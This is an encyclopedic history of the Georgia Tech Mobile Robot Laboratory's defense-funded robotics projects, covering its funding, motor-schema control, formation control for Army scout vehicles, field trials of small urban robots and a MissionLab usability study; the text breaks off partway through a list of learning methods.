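# Military robotics projects of the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Laboratory

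## The laboratory, its sponsors and its method of controlling robots

The Mobile Robot Laboratory is part of the College of Computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist, has directed it since he joined the university in September 1987. From the early 1990s the group wrote control software for military robots, including scout vehicles, small robots for use in cities and an unmanned combat vehicle. Agencies of the US Department of Defense provided most of the money. Arkin later became known to a wider public for his view of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. He thought they were coming, and that engineers should work out how to make them obey the laws of war.

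### From factories to defense money

Arkin came to Atlanta with a new doctorate from the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and a design for a robot control system. A Georgia Tech foundation gave him $93,000 for equipment, according to his curriculum vitae. The university's own manufacturing program funded his first research projects there, at $7,200 to $8,000 a year. Factories already used automatic guided vehicles, carts that follow a fixed route, and his first project was subtitled "Leaving the Guide Behind". *Autonomous navigation in a manufacturing environment* (Arkin and Murphy, 1990) reviewed such vehicles and presented Arkin's system as a general one for experiments with mobile robots.

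Arkin told Ubois, who interviewed him for the Italian foundation Fondazione Bassetti, that "manufacturing was going to pay the bills, and then the military came along." The military would help to fund his students. His first award from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in 1993, was worth about $190,000 a year, some 25 times as much as one of the manufacturing projects.

The remark overstates the change. An Army grant had already helped to pay for Arkin's work in Massachusetts, and from 1989 to 1992 he was a co-investigator on a $419,109 Navy contract for fault-tolerant control systems. Civilian work also continued. The laboratory's *Research Projects* page lists nuclear waste inspection, a robot architecture for Honda and several projects for the National Science Foundation, and Arkin consulted for Sony on its robot dog, Aibo, for ten years.

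### How the agencies pay, and what they paid

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, called ARPA from 1993 to 1996) runs no laboratories. It works mainly through contracts with companies, universities, nonprofit organizations and federal laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). Its program managers, who usually stay for three to five years, start their own programs and may choose projects without outside peer review. According to DARPA's *Academia* page, a university responds to an open announcement with a proposal, which DARPA reviews before awarding a contract.

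The Army Research Office pays for basic research outside the Army and selects proposals competitively. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army Research Office* page, it takes "the most long-range Army view" of changes in technology. The Office of Naval Research funds university research for the Navy and sometimes handles other agencies' money. For example, Arkin's 1993 award was ARPA money under a Navy grant number. The office also takes part in MURI, a Defense Department program for interdisciplinary research teams, which it describes as a competition for work that should serve defense first and may also have commercial uses.

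Often the university has no direct contract with the agency. A prime contractor signs with the agency and then pays another organization, the subcontractor, to do part of the work. Georgia Tech has been on both sides of that arrangement. These are the main defense awards in Arkin's curriculum vitae:

| Dates | Sponsor | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1993–Mar 1997 | ARPA, through the Office of Naval Research | Control of robot teams in hostile environments | $659,567 |
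| Jun 1998–May 2000 | DARPA, with an Army vehicle command | Tactical Mobile Robotics: teams of small robots | $1,209,162, including Honeywell's share |
| Sep 1999–Dec 2003 | DARPA | Robots that learn at several levels of their software | $2,044,951 |
| Feb 2001–Aug 2002 | DARPA, subcontract from the contractor SAIC | Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle | $233,790 |
| Sep 2001–Mar 2003 | DARPA, subcontract from the contractor TRW | Communications for the Army's Future Combat Systems | $319,439 |
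| Aug 2002–Dec 2005 | DARPA and the Office of Naval Research | MARS 2020: robot teams for situational awareness | $1,338,282, Georgia Tech's share |
| Jan 2005–Oct 2006 | DARPA and the Office of Naval Research | Missions and task-sharing for several vehicles | $435,000 |
| Jul 2006–Jun 2009 | Army Research Office | "An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment" | $290,437 |
| May 2008–Dec 2014 | Office of Naval Research, subcontract from the University of Pennsylvania | HUNT: networked teams of unlike robots | $1,975,000, Georgia Tech's share |
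| Jul 2011–Oct 2016 | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Predicting a robot mission's performance beforehand | $1,742,793 |
| Nov 2018–Nov 2021 | DARPA, subcontract from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency | Subterranean Challenge: cooperative mapping underground | $961,164 |

The amounts in the table do not all measure the same thing. For MARS 2020 and HUNT, Arkin gives only what Georgia Tech received. The Tactical Mobile Robotics figure is the whole budget in the 1997 proposal *Real-time Cooperative Behavior for Tactical Mobile Robot Teams*, which had Georgia Tech as prime contractor and Honeywell as subcontractor, so the laboratory did not receive all of it. The table also leaves out smaller awards and one large project in which Arkin led only a part. The Army spent $2.5 million on that project, an autonomous scout helicopter testbed, from 1994 to 1996, and about $500,000 of it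 went to his team.

With those cautions, the seven DARPA-linked awards of 1993–2006 total $6,240,191, about 21 times the Army's ethics grant of $290,437. Excluding all the Tactical Mobile Robotics money, including Honeywell's share, still leaves just over $5 million. The ethics grant lasted three years and the seven awards spanned thirteen, so the annual averages are closer, at roughly $97,000 and $480,000. The ethics grant was a small basic-research project compared with this long run of engineering. It also did not end Arkin's engineering work, as the three later awards in the table are worth about $4.7 million.

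### Taking the money, and refusing it

Arkin told Ubois that he had received considerable Defense Department funding "as any normal American professor in robotics" would. That seems a fair description of the field, since Connecticut Public (2014) reported that academic roboticists who had never taken military money were hard to find. It named Illah Nourbakhsh as one of the few.

Ronald Arkin, the laboratory's director, required that its military work be unclassified and that he be free to publish it. He wanted to be able to discuss it with anyone in the world and to keep the knowledge from ending up, as he put it, "out of balance". He did not look down on colleagues who had made a different commitment and did classified research. His terms may have been easy for a university group doing fundamental research to obtain, since DARPA, at least today, supports the publication of such research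 as far as it can. The terms covered only access to the results, so any army, including the one that had paid for the work, could use a published method.

Arkin said he had no difficulty accepting defense funding, "especially when our nation is at war", and called this a personal commitment. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had refused such funding and attacked people who accepted it. Arkin admired Wiener's stand but believed that the defense industry had overpowered him and that the quarrel had set back cybernetics. He preferred to work with the sponsors and try to influence them.

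Arkin cited Ben Kuipers, a computer scientist then at the University of Texas at Austin, as a colleague who refused military funding, and attributed this to his Quaker faith. According to *A Focus on Trust*, Mackenzie's profile for Swarthmore College's magazine, Kuipers was a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and joined the Quakers in 1975. DARPA paid for his postdoctoral year, during which he kept working on how a robot could map the space around it from sensor data. When he looked for further support, he found that the only likely sponsors wanted the technology for cruise missiles, and he decided never to take military money again.

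Kuipers accepted that military agencies pay for some virtuous research, but he refused even the harmless projects because he regarded his refusal as a testimony, and "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful", as Trinity News quoted him. Making an exception for each benign grant would make it less clear. He and Arkin differed mainly over what a refusal achieves. Kuipers valued the signal it sent to others, while Arkin looked at Wiener's example and concluded that such signals had made little difference.

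Kuipers refused military funding and still supervised 32 doctoral students at Texas and five more at the University of Michigan. He worked largely on how computers can represent common-sense knowledge. Teams of robotic scout vehicles would probably have been harder to fund without the military.

### Motor schemas

Arkin's robots used behavior-based control, in which a robot follows several simple rules at once. Each rule links something the sensors detect directly to a movement. The robot can act without a complete model of its surroundings.

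Arkin called his rules motor schemas, a term borrowed from psychology and neurology. Part of the idea came from Arbib and House's model of how a frog gets around a fence to reach a worm, which used one field of attraction toward the prey and another of repulsion from the barrier. In *Motor Schema — Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, Arkin (1989) turned these fields into two schemas, move-to-goal and avoid-static-obstacle, and added others for tasks such as staying on a path.

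The output of each schema is a vector, that is, a direction and a strength of movement. Georgia Tech and Honeywell state the rule for combining them in their 1997 proposal. The software multiplies each vector by a gain, a number that sets how much that schema counts. It adds the results, then normalizes the sum, which means scaling it to a standard length. Here is an invented example, in which the first number in each pair points straight toward the goal and the second points to the left:

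- Move-to-goal gives (1, 0) with a gain of 1, so it contributes (1, 0).
- Avoid-static-obstacle gives (−0.3, 0.6) with a gain of 1.5, so it contributes (−0.45, 0.9).
- The sum is (0.55, 0.9), a heading about 59 degrees to the left of the goal. Normalized to a length of 1, it is roughly (0.52, 0.85).

If the programmer cuts the obstacle gain to 0.5, the sum becomes (0.85, 0.3) and the robot turns only about 19 degrees, even though its sensors detect the same scene as before.

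In Arkin's simulations, the strength of the push from an obstacle depended on distance. It was zero beyond a chosen range *S* from the obstacle's center and infinite inside the obstacle, whose radius was *R*. In between, at distance *d* from the center and with gain *G*, it was *G*(*S* − *d*)/(*S* − *R*), so it grew steadily as the robot came closer. A suspected obstacle produced no push until the perception software's confidence that it existed was high enough, so a shadow mistaken for an obstacle could be discarded without ever affecting the robot's movement. The calculation took little computing because the robot worked out the vectors only for its current position.

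Arkin tried the method on HARV, a mobile robot that sensed its surroundings with ultrasound. Five schemas were enough for it to wander around a laboratory, travel down halls, avoid obstacles outdoors and follow a moving object. People could herd it by walking behind it, and some observers compared it to a sheep. HARV moved at only 0.3 to 0.4 feet per second because a full ultrasonic scan took two or three seconds to collect and process, and the outdated data made it rock from side to side in tight places. Getting through doorways required careful tuning of the gains. Arkin described these runs but did not report success rates, so they show that summing vectors could work but not how often it did. The motor schemas produced only movement, and nothing in the 1989 design identified a target or decided whether to attack one.

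### AuRA: adding a planner

A well-known weakness of adding vectors is that they can cancel out. A robot heading straight at an obstacle may stop where the pull of the goal equals the push of the obstacle, and in a dead end it may rock back and forth indefinitely. One of Arkin's remedies was a schema that added a small random vector to nudge the robot off a balance point. A dead end required more than this, because the robot might first have to move away from the goal to get out.

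The laboratory planned its robots' movements with the Autonomous Robot Architecture (AuRA), which Arkin had developed for his doctorate. *Planning to Behave*, by Arkin and MacKenzie, describes AuRA's planner as having three levels. The mission planner deals with the purpose of the whole trip, the navigator uses a stored map to plan a route of straight legs, and the pilot chooses the schemas and their settings for each leg. The schemas then drive the robot without consulting the map. If they fail to reach the goal, the software calls the planner again to find another route. The planner first uses the model of the surroundings that the robot has built up while moving, and uses the stored map only if that fails.

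The division was useful when an obstacle blocked the robot's path. If the obstacle covers the full width of a sidewalk and the robot stops, the stay-on-path schema can lower its own gain, let the robot leave the sidewalk and pull it back once it is past. In a hallway the same response would drive the robot into the wall, so the schema keeps its full strength, and the robot stops and requests a new route from the navigator. The pilot selects the response when it sets up the schema, because the map shows which kind of path lies ahead.

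For longer tasks, the plan was a diagram of states. Each state had its own set of active schemas, and particular events moved the robot from one state to the next. The laboratory's mission-design software, MissionLab, later let users draw these diagrams on a screen. The set of schemas was also easy to extend, since a new behavior only had to add one more vector to the sum. When the group began work on the Army's scout vehicles in the 1990s, it treated keeping a place in formation as one of those vectors.

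## Robot scout vehicles for the Army, 1993–1997

Army scouts drive ahead of the main force and report on the enemy's positions and capabilities. In the 1990s a scout platoon had four to six crewed vehicles. DARPA's Unmanned Ground Vehicle Demo II program aimed to give some of this dangerous work to robots. The laboratory wrote software that would let the robots travel and take orders as a team.

An earlier program, Demo I, had concentrated on teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot from a distance throughout its task. According to the Defense Department's *Unmanned Ground Vehicle Master Plan* (1992), teleoperation was already feasible but took a lot of labor, while autonomous operation was feasible only in a few highly structured settings. The department wanted Demo II to reach a stage in between, with one control unit supervising four vehicles that drove themselves and screened a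 larger force by watching for the enemy. It hoped to be able to field autonomous vehicles by 2010.

Demo II used HMMWVs, the Army's four-wheel-drive utility vehicles, also called Humvees. According to Gage (1995), in *UGV History 101*, they had about four times the payload of the smaller robot vehicle that was the alternative. They were meant to find targets but not fire at them. Congress had prohibited mounting weapons on robots in December 1987, so an Army anti-tank robot became a reconnaissance vehicle. Unarmed robots could still take part in an attack by marking targets for laser-guided missiles and artillery shells, as remotely driven vehicles did in a 1989 demonstration.

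The aerospace company Martin Marietta, which became part of Lockheed Martin in 1995, assembled the system. Gage does not list Georgia Tech among the co-contractors. The university contributed through Real-time Planning and Control, another DARPA program, which had Demo II as a customer.

### How a robot finds its place in a formation

Tucker Balch, a doctoral student in the laboratory, had flown F-15s for the Air Force. Fighter pilots in a formation each watch a different part of the sky, depending on their position. Balch and Arkin (1999), in *Behavior-based Formation Control for Multi-robot Teams*, applied the same idea to scout vehicles on the ground, so that each could point its sensors at a different sector.

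They took four formations from an Army field manual: the line (side by side), the column (one behind another), the wedge (a V) and the diamond. A column suits fast travel on a road, and a line suits a sweep across a desert. Each robot has a number that determines its place in each formation. Balch and Arkin described three ways for it to work out where that place is at any moment:

- With a unit-center reference, each robot averages the positions of all the robots and finds its place relative to that average.
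- With a leader reference, each robot finds its place relative to Robot 1, which ignores the formation and simply drives toward the goal.
- With a neighbor reference, each robot keeps its position relative to one other robot, chosen beforehand.

The formation faces along a line from the unit center to the next waypoint. The robots recalculate everything at each step.

A motor schema called maintain-formation then produces a vector that pulls the robot toward its correct place. The pull is at full strength beyond an outer radius and weakens steadily inside it, reaching zero at the edge of a small "dead zone" around the correct place. The dead zone keeps a robot with slightly wrong position data from constantly correcting itself. In the simulations the outer radius was 25 meters, the full strength was 1 and there was no dead zone, so a robot 10 meters out of place received a pull of 0.4.

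Suppose the robot in the earlier example, which was turning left around an obstacle, is 10 meters to the left of its position in the formation. Maintain-formation adds (0, −0.4) to the previous sum of (0.55, 0.9), giving (0.55, 0.5). The heading changes from about 59 degrees left of the goal to about 42 degrees. The robot still turns away from the obstacle, but less sharply.

The roboticist Lynne Parker had simulated robots traveling in a line, but her control system let only one behavior control a robot at a time, so it could either avoid a hazard or move into formation. Balch and Arkin's robots could do both at once because they added the behaviors' vectors together, and the gains determined how strongly the formation influenced their movement. If a team met a barrier much wider than itself, a high formation gain would keep the robots together as they went around one side, while a strong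 pull toward the goal could split the team, with some robots going around each side.

### The simulation experiments

Balch and Arkin tested the unit-center and leader references with four simulated robots spaced 50 meters apart. In the first experiment, which had no obstacles, the robots drove 250 meters, turned right 90 degrees and drove another 250 meters. In the second, they crossed 500 meters of terrain where obstacles 10 to 15 meters wide covered 2% of the ground. Balch and Arkin ran each combination of formation and reference ten times.

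The researchers measured the distance driven, the average distance from the correct position, and the share of time that a robot was more than 5 meters out of position. The table gives the last two measures.

| Formation | Turn, unit center | Turn, leader | Obstacles, unit center | Obstacles, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 6.8 m, 20.8% | 11.4 m, 21.6% | 5.2 m, 38.9% | 7.1 m, 34.8% |
| Wedge | 9.4 m, 25.6% | 9.1 m, 17.3% | 5.2 m, 37.9% | 9.5 m, 37.2% |
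| Column | 8.4 m, 22.4% | 21.1 m, 32.4% | 3.4 m, 23.2% | 6.4 m, 28.5% |
| Line | 8.5 m, 25.7% | 8.2 m, 18.9% | 5.3 m, 36.1% | 9.4 m, 35.6% |

In turns, the diamond did best with the unit-center reference, and the line and wedge did best with the leader reference. A unit-center formation appears to rotate around its middle, and no robot in a diamond is more than 50 meters from it, compared with 75 meters in the other formations. A leader-referenced formation swings around its leader instead, so the last robot in a column, 150 meters behind, has to cover a wide arc. This helps explain why the leader-referenced column did so badly. Its robots drove 16% farther than the length of the course, compared with 4% for the unit-center column.

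The column did best among obstacles with either reference, and the unit-center column did best of all. A column is narrow, so once the first robot has moved aside for an obstacle, the others can follow its path. The unit-center reference also had the useful side effect of slowing the other robots when an obstacle held one back, because the delayed robot held back the team's average position until it got free. With a leader reference, the rest of the team drove on.

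Balch and Arkin concluded that the unit-center reference was better in most cases. It had a lower average error in six of the eight comparisons, but the leader reference had less time out of place in five of the eight. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, the leader-referenced diamond was out of place 34.8% of the time among obstacles, with a standard deviation of 21.8 percentage points. The column's advantage among obstacles is more convincing because it was fairly large and appeared with both references.

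The unit-center reference also has practical drawbacks. Every robot has to broadcast its position, whereas a leader reference needs only one transmitter and cuts a four-robot team's radio traffic by 75%. And a person driving the lead vehicle can hardly calculate the team's average position while avoiding obstacles.

### From the laboratory floor to Denver

The simulated robots knew one another's positions exactly and without delay. To test the method with real sensors, Balch and Arkin ran it on two small wheeled robots, Shannon and Sally, in an area of about 10 by 5 meters with wastebaskets as obstacles. The robots exchanged positions by radio with a delay of about one second. They kept their places in line, wedge and column formations except briefly while avoiding the wastebaskets, and one robot again held back when the other was delayed. Balch and Arkin compared the tracks with matching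 simulations and attributed the differences mainly to sensor noise and position errors. They did not report scores like those in the table.

The HMMWVs required a different version of the method because their control software did not add vectors. Each behavior voted for one or more of 30 steering angles, and the angle with the most votes won. Behaviors voted separately on speed, and the lowest vote won. Balch and Arkin therefore split the formation behavior in two, as pilots do. One part steered to correct sideways errors, and the other changed speed to correct errors forward or back. The speed rule let a vehicle slow down to keep formation but not speed up, so one that fell behind a leader might never catch up. For this reason, the team used only the unit-center reference on the HMMWVs.

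Lockheed Martin installed the software, and in the summer of 1995 two HMMWVs ran it near Denver at Demo C, one of the program's interim demonstrations. They followed a one-kilometer course across open, rolling ground and changed smoothly from column to wedge to line and back to column. The main problem was communication. Position reports sometimes arrived up to seven seconds late, and a vehicle moving at 5 meters per second would cover 35 meters in that time. Balch and Arkin suggested that vehicles locate their teammates with their own sensors instead.

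The demonstration was smaller than the researchers had planned. In their 1995 paper, *Motor Schema-based Formation Control for Multiagent Robot Teams*, Balch and Arkin expected the formation behaviors to run on four military vehicles as part of Demo II. Lockheed Martin built all four, but according to the 1999 account, no more than three had driven in formation at once. The Denver run showed that the method could work outdoors on full-sized vehicles, but it did not test the four-vehicle results from the simulations, and Balch and Arkin gave no average position error for it.

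### One commander for the whole team

Steering four scouts separately would soon overwhelm one person. The laboratory's alternative was team teleautonomy, in which a person influences the whole team while each robot still controls its own movement. *Multiagent Teleautonomous Behavioral Control* (Ali and Arkin, 2000) describes two forms of it.

In the first form, the commander picks a direction and a strength on an on-screen joystick, and the software adds that vector to every robot's sum. The robots still avoid obstacles and one another. In the second form, the commander changes the gains, usually through sliders named after personality traits. Raising "aggressiveness" strengthens the pull of the goal and weakens the push from obstacles, so the robots take more direct but riskier paths. Raising "wanderlust" makes them move more randomly and weakens the pull of the formation.

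Ali and Arkin first tried the joystick in simulation. Three robots had to find six objects and carry them back to a base. When a person guided them only while none of them could detect an object, they needed on average 67% of the steps they took alone. In a second task, in which five robots had to cover a whole floor, similar help saved only 4%. Constant steering often made the robots slower than no steering, because the person's knowledge helped only until the robots could sense the same thing themselves, and further guidance then got in their way.

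Because vector addition can leave robots stuck in dead ends, the researchers tested whether an operator could free two real robots. They built a dead end out of chairs, and both robots got stuck in it as expected. An operator two floors above steered them out with the joystick, and they continued to their destination by themselves. In another test the dead end had a narrow gap, and the operator slowly raised the robots' aggressiveness until they squeezed through. Ali and Arkin warned that too much aggressiveness, or too strong a joystick vector, could drive robots into obstacles. The joystick also could not spread a team out, because every robot received the same vector.

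Lockheed Martin added the joystick form to the Demo II software. Military observers at Demo C saw it only in simulation, according to Georgia Tech and Honeywell. The trait sliders were part of the laboratory's own software, MissionLab.

### MissionLab

A scout platoon has to change its behavior as a mission proceeds, but formations and joysticks control only its movement within one stage. As part of its work for Demo II, the laboratory developed MissionLab so that people without programming skills could specify the changes in behavior.

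*Multiagent Mission Specification and Execution*, by MacKenzie, Arkin and Cameron, explains the process using the example of a robot that collects soda cans. The user draws a circle for each state, such as looking for a can or picking one up, and chooses the behaviors for that state, which AuRA's planner had previously done. Each arrow between states has a trigger, a condition the robot can detect, such as "can found". If the robot drops the can on the way to the basket, another trigger sends it back to the previous state to try again.

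The user could finish the diagram before choosing a robot. A step called binding then matched the mission to a particular robot's sensors and motors and checked that the robot's software had the necessary behaviors. For the laboratory's own robots, MissionLab converted the diagram into C++ code that could control a simulated or real robot. For the Demo II vehicles, it produced a script in a language developed at Carnegie Mellon University.

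The researchers tested this flexibility with a mission in which a robot passed two waypoints, accepted remote steering and returned to its starting area. The same diagram ran in MissionLab's simulator, on a real laboratory robot and, after a new binding, in Carnegie Mellon's simulator. The military vehicles had only three behaviors available: moving to a goal, following a road and teleoperation.

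MacKenzie and colleagues also simulated a complete scouting mission with four robots. The robots set out in line, formed a column to pass through a gap in the friendly front line, advanced in a wedge, and occupied the objective in a diamond. Two laboratory robots later ran a simpler mission with one change of formation. At Demo C, the laboratory used MissionLab to specify several scouting tasks for two off-road vehicles, and it showed the system again at Demo II's closing workshop in June 1996.

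### The laboratory's own Hummer

By 1997 the laboratory also had its own full-sized vehicle, a Hummer, the civilian version of the HMMWV. Bentivegna, Ali and colleagues, in *Design and Implementation of a Teleautonomous Hummer*, describe how they automated its steering, brake and throttle. One motor pulled the brake pedal with a chain, and another turned the steering wheel with a belt that would slip if someone in the driver's seat took hold of the wheel. The factory-installed cruise control worked the throttle. An operator set a compass direction and a speed by clicking on MissionLab's joystick on a laptop, and computers in the vehicle turned these into movements of the controls.

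The team drove the Hummer through the lanes of a crowded parking lot and made turns, circles and figure eights in an empty one. The operator controlled it from a parked vehicle, while another person sat in the Hummer's driver's seat for safety. The Hummer went where the operator intended, but it had to move slowly near obstacles because it could not yet avoid them by itself. These runs were teleoperation, although the paper's title uses the word "teleautonomous", and sharing control between the operator and the vehicle was left for future work. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research paid for the project under the same grant that supported the formation work and MissionLab.

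## Small robots and robot teams for urban missions, 1998–2014

The laboratory joined DARPA's Tactical Mobile Robotics program in June 1998 and turned from full-sized vehicles to robots small enough to work inside buildings. DARPA wanted these robots for soldiers fighting in cities. The researchers counted successes and failures, which they had not done for the Denver run, so the program provides the best evidence of how reliably the laboratory's military software worked.

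### From the proposal to the trials

In December 1997 Georgia Tech and Honeywell proposed software for a team of up to ten small robots that would scout ahead of soldiers, survey buildings and take part in urban assaults. They assumed the enemy would destroy some robots and jam their radios, and that the rest would have to carry on. The planned behaviors included ambushing the enemy and bounding overwatch, in which one robot protects another while it advances. Other behaviors would keep robots out of open areas and off ridgelines, where an enemy could see their silhouettes. The project was to end with a full team carrying out a multi-step mission outdoors, with the laboratory's Hummer as the operator's base.

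Communication was one of the four research tasks. In earlier simulations funded by the National Science Foundation, robots did not need to exchange messages if they could tell from their surroundings how the work was going. Where messages did help, one bit about each robot's state usually helped about as much as a more complex message. The group wanted to extend these results to larger teams under electronic attack. It dropped the communication research early in the program at the government's request, for reasons not stated in Georgia Tech's final report of February 2001.

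The two major demonstrations were also much narrower than the proposal. In every field run that the final report describes, a single robot carried out the mission. The runs included no assault, opponent or deliberate jamming. MissionLab included team behaviors such as bounding overwatch, but the researchers reported no field test of whether a team could continue after losing a member.

The researchers worked on a scenario in which a robot checks a hospital for contamination, rather than on an assault. The scenario had three phases: approaching the building, climbing stairs and inspecting rooms. They did not test the stair climbing. The robot they planned to use for it, the Urban Robot or "Urbie", had arrived only a few weeks before the first demonstration, where it only drove back and forth.

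### One run through the hospital

The first demonstration took place in 2000 at Fort Sam Houston, an Army post in Texas. For the indoor phase the team used a Pioneer AT, a commercial robot with four wheels, and added a laptop, a camera and a ring of ultrasonic sensors. They assembled the mission in MissionLab from ten states and ten triggers, using types of state and trigger that they had programmed before they arrived. Compiling it took 17 seconds. A run then went as follows:

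1. The robot left the room in which it had started.
2. It used its ultrasonic sensors to find the hallway.
3. It followed the hallway and steered around obstacles.
4. It looked for the doorway of the second room on the right, about 50 feet from the start.
5. It entered the room.
6. It searched the camera image for an object of a particular color.

The colored object stood in for a hazard because the robot had no sensor that could detect contamination. Arkin, Collins and Endo called color detection a placeholder for the more advanced vision systems that other contractors were developing, in *Tactical Mobile Robot Mission Specification and Execution*. The runs tested whether a robot could reach the right room and respond to something in it, not whether it could recognize a real biological hazard.

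A successful run took 112 seconds on average. The robot steered itself and moved at about 0.3 meters per second, roughly three times as fast as HARV in the 1980s.

### How often the robots succeeded

The second demonstration was at the Montgomery County Public Safety Training Academy in Maryland. Georgia Tech reported these results from the two sites:

| Trial | Robot | Successful runs | Causes of failure |
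|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Sam Houston, indoors | Pioneer AT | 6 of 8 | One missed doorway, one missed object |
| Maryland, indoors | Urban Robot | 8 of 10 | Minor errors in measuring distances |
| Maryland, outdoors | Pioneer AT | 3 of 3 | None |

When the robot at Fort Sam Houston missed the doorway, it stopped because the mission included no alternative for that case. The researchers thought they could have fixed this with more time to develop the mission. In the other failure, the robot did not detect the colored object, probably because of the lighting.

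They had chosen these eight runs for analysis and discarded an unreported number of others that interference or a wrong configuration had spoiled. The 75% success rate therefore applies only to runs in which the equipment was working properly. Excluding runs spoiled by interference is significant because the program had set out to build robots for electronic warfare. Even without an enemy at the site, the participants' own radio modems disturbed video signals in the same frequency band.

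In Maryland the robot worked in a dimly lit "burn building", where it had to follow a hallway, look for a biohazard sign on the wall, enter a doorway and find a labeled bucket. The team had moved the mission to the Urban Robot and added a laser scanner, because ultrasonic sensors had proved inadequate even for simple obstacle avoidance. The ten runs were consecutive, which makes the result more trustworthy than the one from Fort Sam Houston. However, the researchers started counting only after adjusting the mission to the building. The result shows that the robot could repeat a search in a hallway its programmers knew, but not that it could search an unfamiliar building, where a soldier would be more likely to need it.

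The samples are also small. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 35% to 97% at Fort Sam Houston and about 44% to 97% in Maryland, so the results do not show that the second robot was more reliable than the first. Even a robot that failed one run in three would complete the outdoor mission three times in a row about 30% of the time.

The outdoor robot followed waypoints using differential GPS, which uses a fixed receiver nearby to correct satellite positions. At Fort Sam Houston it covered about 140 meters in five and a quarter minutes. The researchers estimated that its position estimate was accurate to within 10 centimeters more than 95% of the time. Near one tree it lost the satellite signal, usually for 5 to 10 seconds, and estimated its position from the turning of its wheels until the signal returned. Tall grass interfered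 with its ultrasonic sensors and made it weave unnecessarily. In Maryland it drove from the burn building to a position beneath an observation tower, where it could keep watch.

The Maryland missions needed only two commands from the operator, one to put the robot on standby and one to proceed. After that the robot could finish without a radio link to the operator, although outdoors it would lose the GPS corrections and its position estimate would be less accurate. Working without the link would be useful against jamming. It addresses only part of the original problem, because a team also has to coordinate, and the government had cut the research on coordinating with little communication.

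Georgia Tech's final report, dated February 2001, places the Maryland trials in 2001. However, a February 3, 2001 entry on its project website, *GT TMR Home* (1998), announces footage of the demonstration there in October 2000. The website's date is probably right because it is more specific and because the team visited Maryland at least twice, which would have been hard to fit into 2001 before the report.

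### The MissionLab usability study

The proposal had promised software that typical leaders of small military units could use with little training. To test MissionLab, the researchers recruited 29 people, mainly through notices in the computing college and on campus newsgroups. About 90% were undergraduates, and only two had military experience. The researchers classed eight participants as computer novices, eight as intermediates and 13 as experts.

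The participants came for two sessions about a week apart. In the first, they had roughly 15 minutes of instruction and then planned routes by clicking waypoints on a map. One task was to get a robot to a hospital's emergency entrance at night without being seen, and the other was to send two robots to observe an airport that insurgents had seized. In the second session, participants had to build complete diagrams of states and triggers. They first programmed one robot to search the rooms along a hallway for a biohazard, and then two robots to do the same while one watched for sentries.

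The software logged every action. Three evaluators independently checked each finished mission against a list of yes-or-no questions, some of which they treated as critical. In the hospital task, for example, reaching the entrance was critical but avoiding major roads was not.

| Task | Critical criteria met | All criteria met | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital approach, one robot | 82.4% | 63.9% | 8 min 12 s |
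| Airport observation, two robots | 78.5% | 71.4% | 15 min 59 s |
| Hallway search, one robot | 55.3% | 46.6% | 33 min 3 s |
| Hallway search, two robots | 40.4% | 38.1% | 45 min 2 s |

The times are somewhat too high because they often include the discussion afterward. The percentages are average shares of the criteria met, so 55.3% is not the share of missions that would have worked. No participant met all the critical criteria in either hallway task. The researchers had expected a low success rate because they had made these tasks difficult in order to find the software's weak points. They also noted that real users would have more training.

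Still, the hallway search was close to the mission that the laboratory's staff had prepared for the field trials. The robots' success in those trials depended partly on expert programmers. All the participants' missions ran in simulation, so the study did not test how they would handle a robot in the field.

The researchers concluded that MissionLab was effective for people with little or no computer experience, because novices did about as well as experts. Novices met 85% of the critical criteria in the airport task and 43% in the two-robot search, compared with 78% and 48% for experts. But intermediates did worst in all four tasks, with only 19% in the two-robot search. There is no obvious reason why moderate computer experience should be a handicap, so the differences between such small groups may be mostly chance. The groups also seem to have shrunk, since the averages for the second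 session fit a total of 22 participants, only six of them novices.

Another conclusion was that waypoints "definitely contribute to the overall success of the mission". In the hospital task, the more successful participants used 7.3 waypoints on average and the less successful 5.1. However, everyone planned the route with waypoints, so the study could not compare them with another method. The more successful participants may also have placed more waypoints because they were more careful.

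In a separate pilot study, seven people planned missions with two versions of the software, the existing one with circles and arrows and a new one with picture icons. They took 146 seconds on average with the old design and 112 with the new one, and six of the seven preferred the icons. One participant pointed out that the icon for a trigger looked like the military map symbol for a machine gun position. The researchers considered the group too small for firm conclusions.

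### What became of the program

A Navy research center in San Diego took over Tactical Mobile Robotics at the end of fiscal year 2002. Two years later, *Enhancing Functionality and Autonomy in Man-Portable Robots*, by Pacis, Everett and colleagues, gave the center's view of the field. Much of the progress toward autonomy had been in laboratory prototypes, and all the robots that the Defense Department had so far deployed in theaters of operation were "strictly teleoperated".

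Hardware was a problem as well as software. A typical laser scanner weighed 10 pounds and used 20 watts, too much for a robot that a soldier had to carry. The Urban Robot in Maryland had depended on a scanner of the same make. Portable robots normally ran for about four hours on their batteries, but one that carried the program's stereo cameras and laser for avoiding obstacles lasted only 20 minutes. A teleoperated robot did not need this equipment because a person watched the video and steered.

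The center set out to collect the best results of DARPA's robotics programs and transfer them to robots that the military could use. Pacis and colleagues discussed contributions including obstacle avoidance from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, position estimation from the University of Michigan and mapping from the research institute SRI, but none from Georgia Tech. There is little sign that the laboratory's work reached soldiers through the center, though other groups may have used it, since MissionLab was free to download.

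The center was also automating weapon aiming. It had equipped its own research robot, ROBART III, with a pneumatic gun that fired simulated tranquilizer darts or rubber bullets. The robot was to use its cameras to search for a type of target and aim the gun, which would then fire under an operator's supervision.

### Learning robots and mixed teams

In the field trials, people had to adjust each mission to its site. The laboratory's next large project, part of DARPA's Mobile Autonomous Robot Software program (MARS), aimed to let robots make more of these adjustments themselves. It ran from 1999 to 2003. Georgia Tech's *Mobile Autonomous Robot Software* lists five learning methods that the group was adding to MissionLab, and they worked at different levels:

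- Learning momentum changed the gains of the motor schemas while the robot was moving. If a behavior was working well, the robot did more of it.
- Case-based reasoning compared the current situation with stored examples and chose gains or whole groups of behaviors to match.
- A second use of case-based reasoning helped the user to plan a mission, through on-screen "wizards".
- Q-learning used rewards to learn which group of behaviors to activate in which situation.
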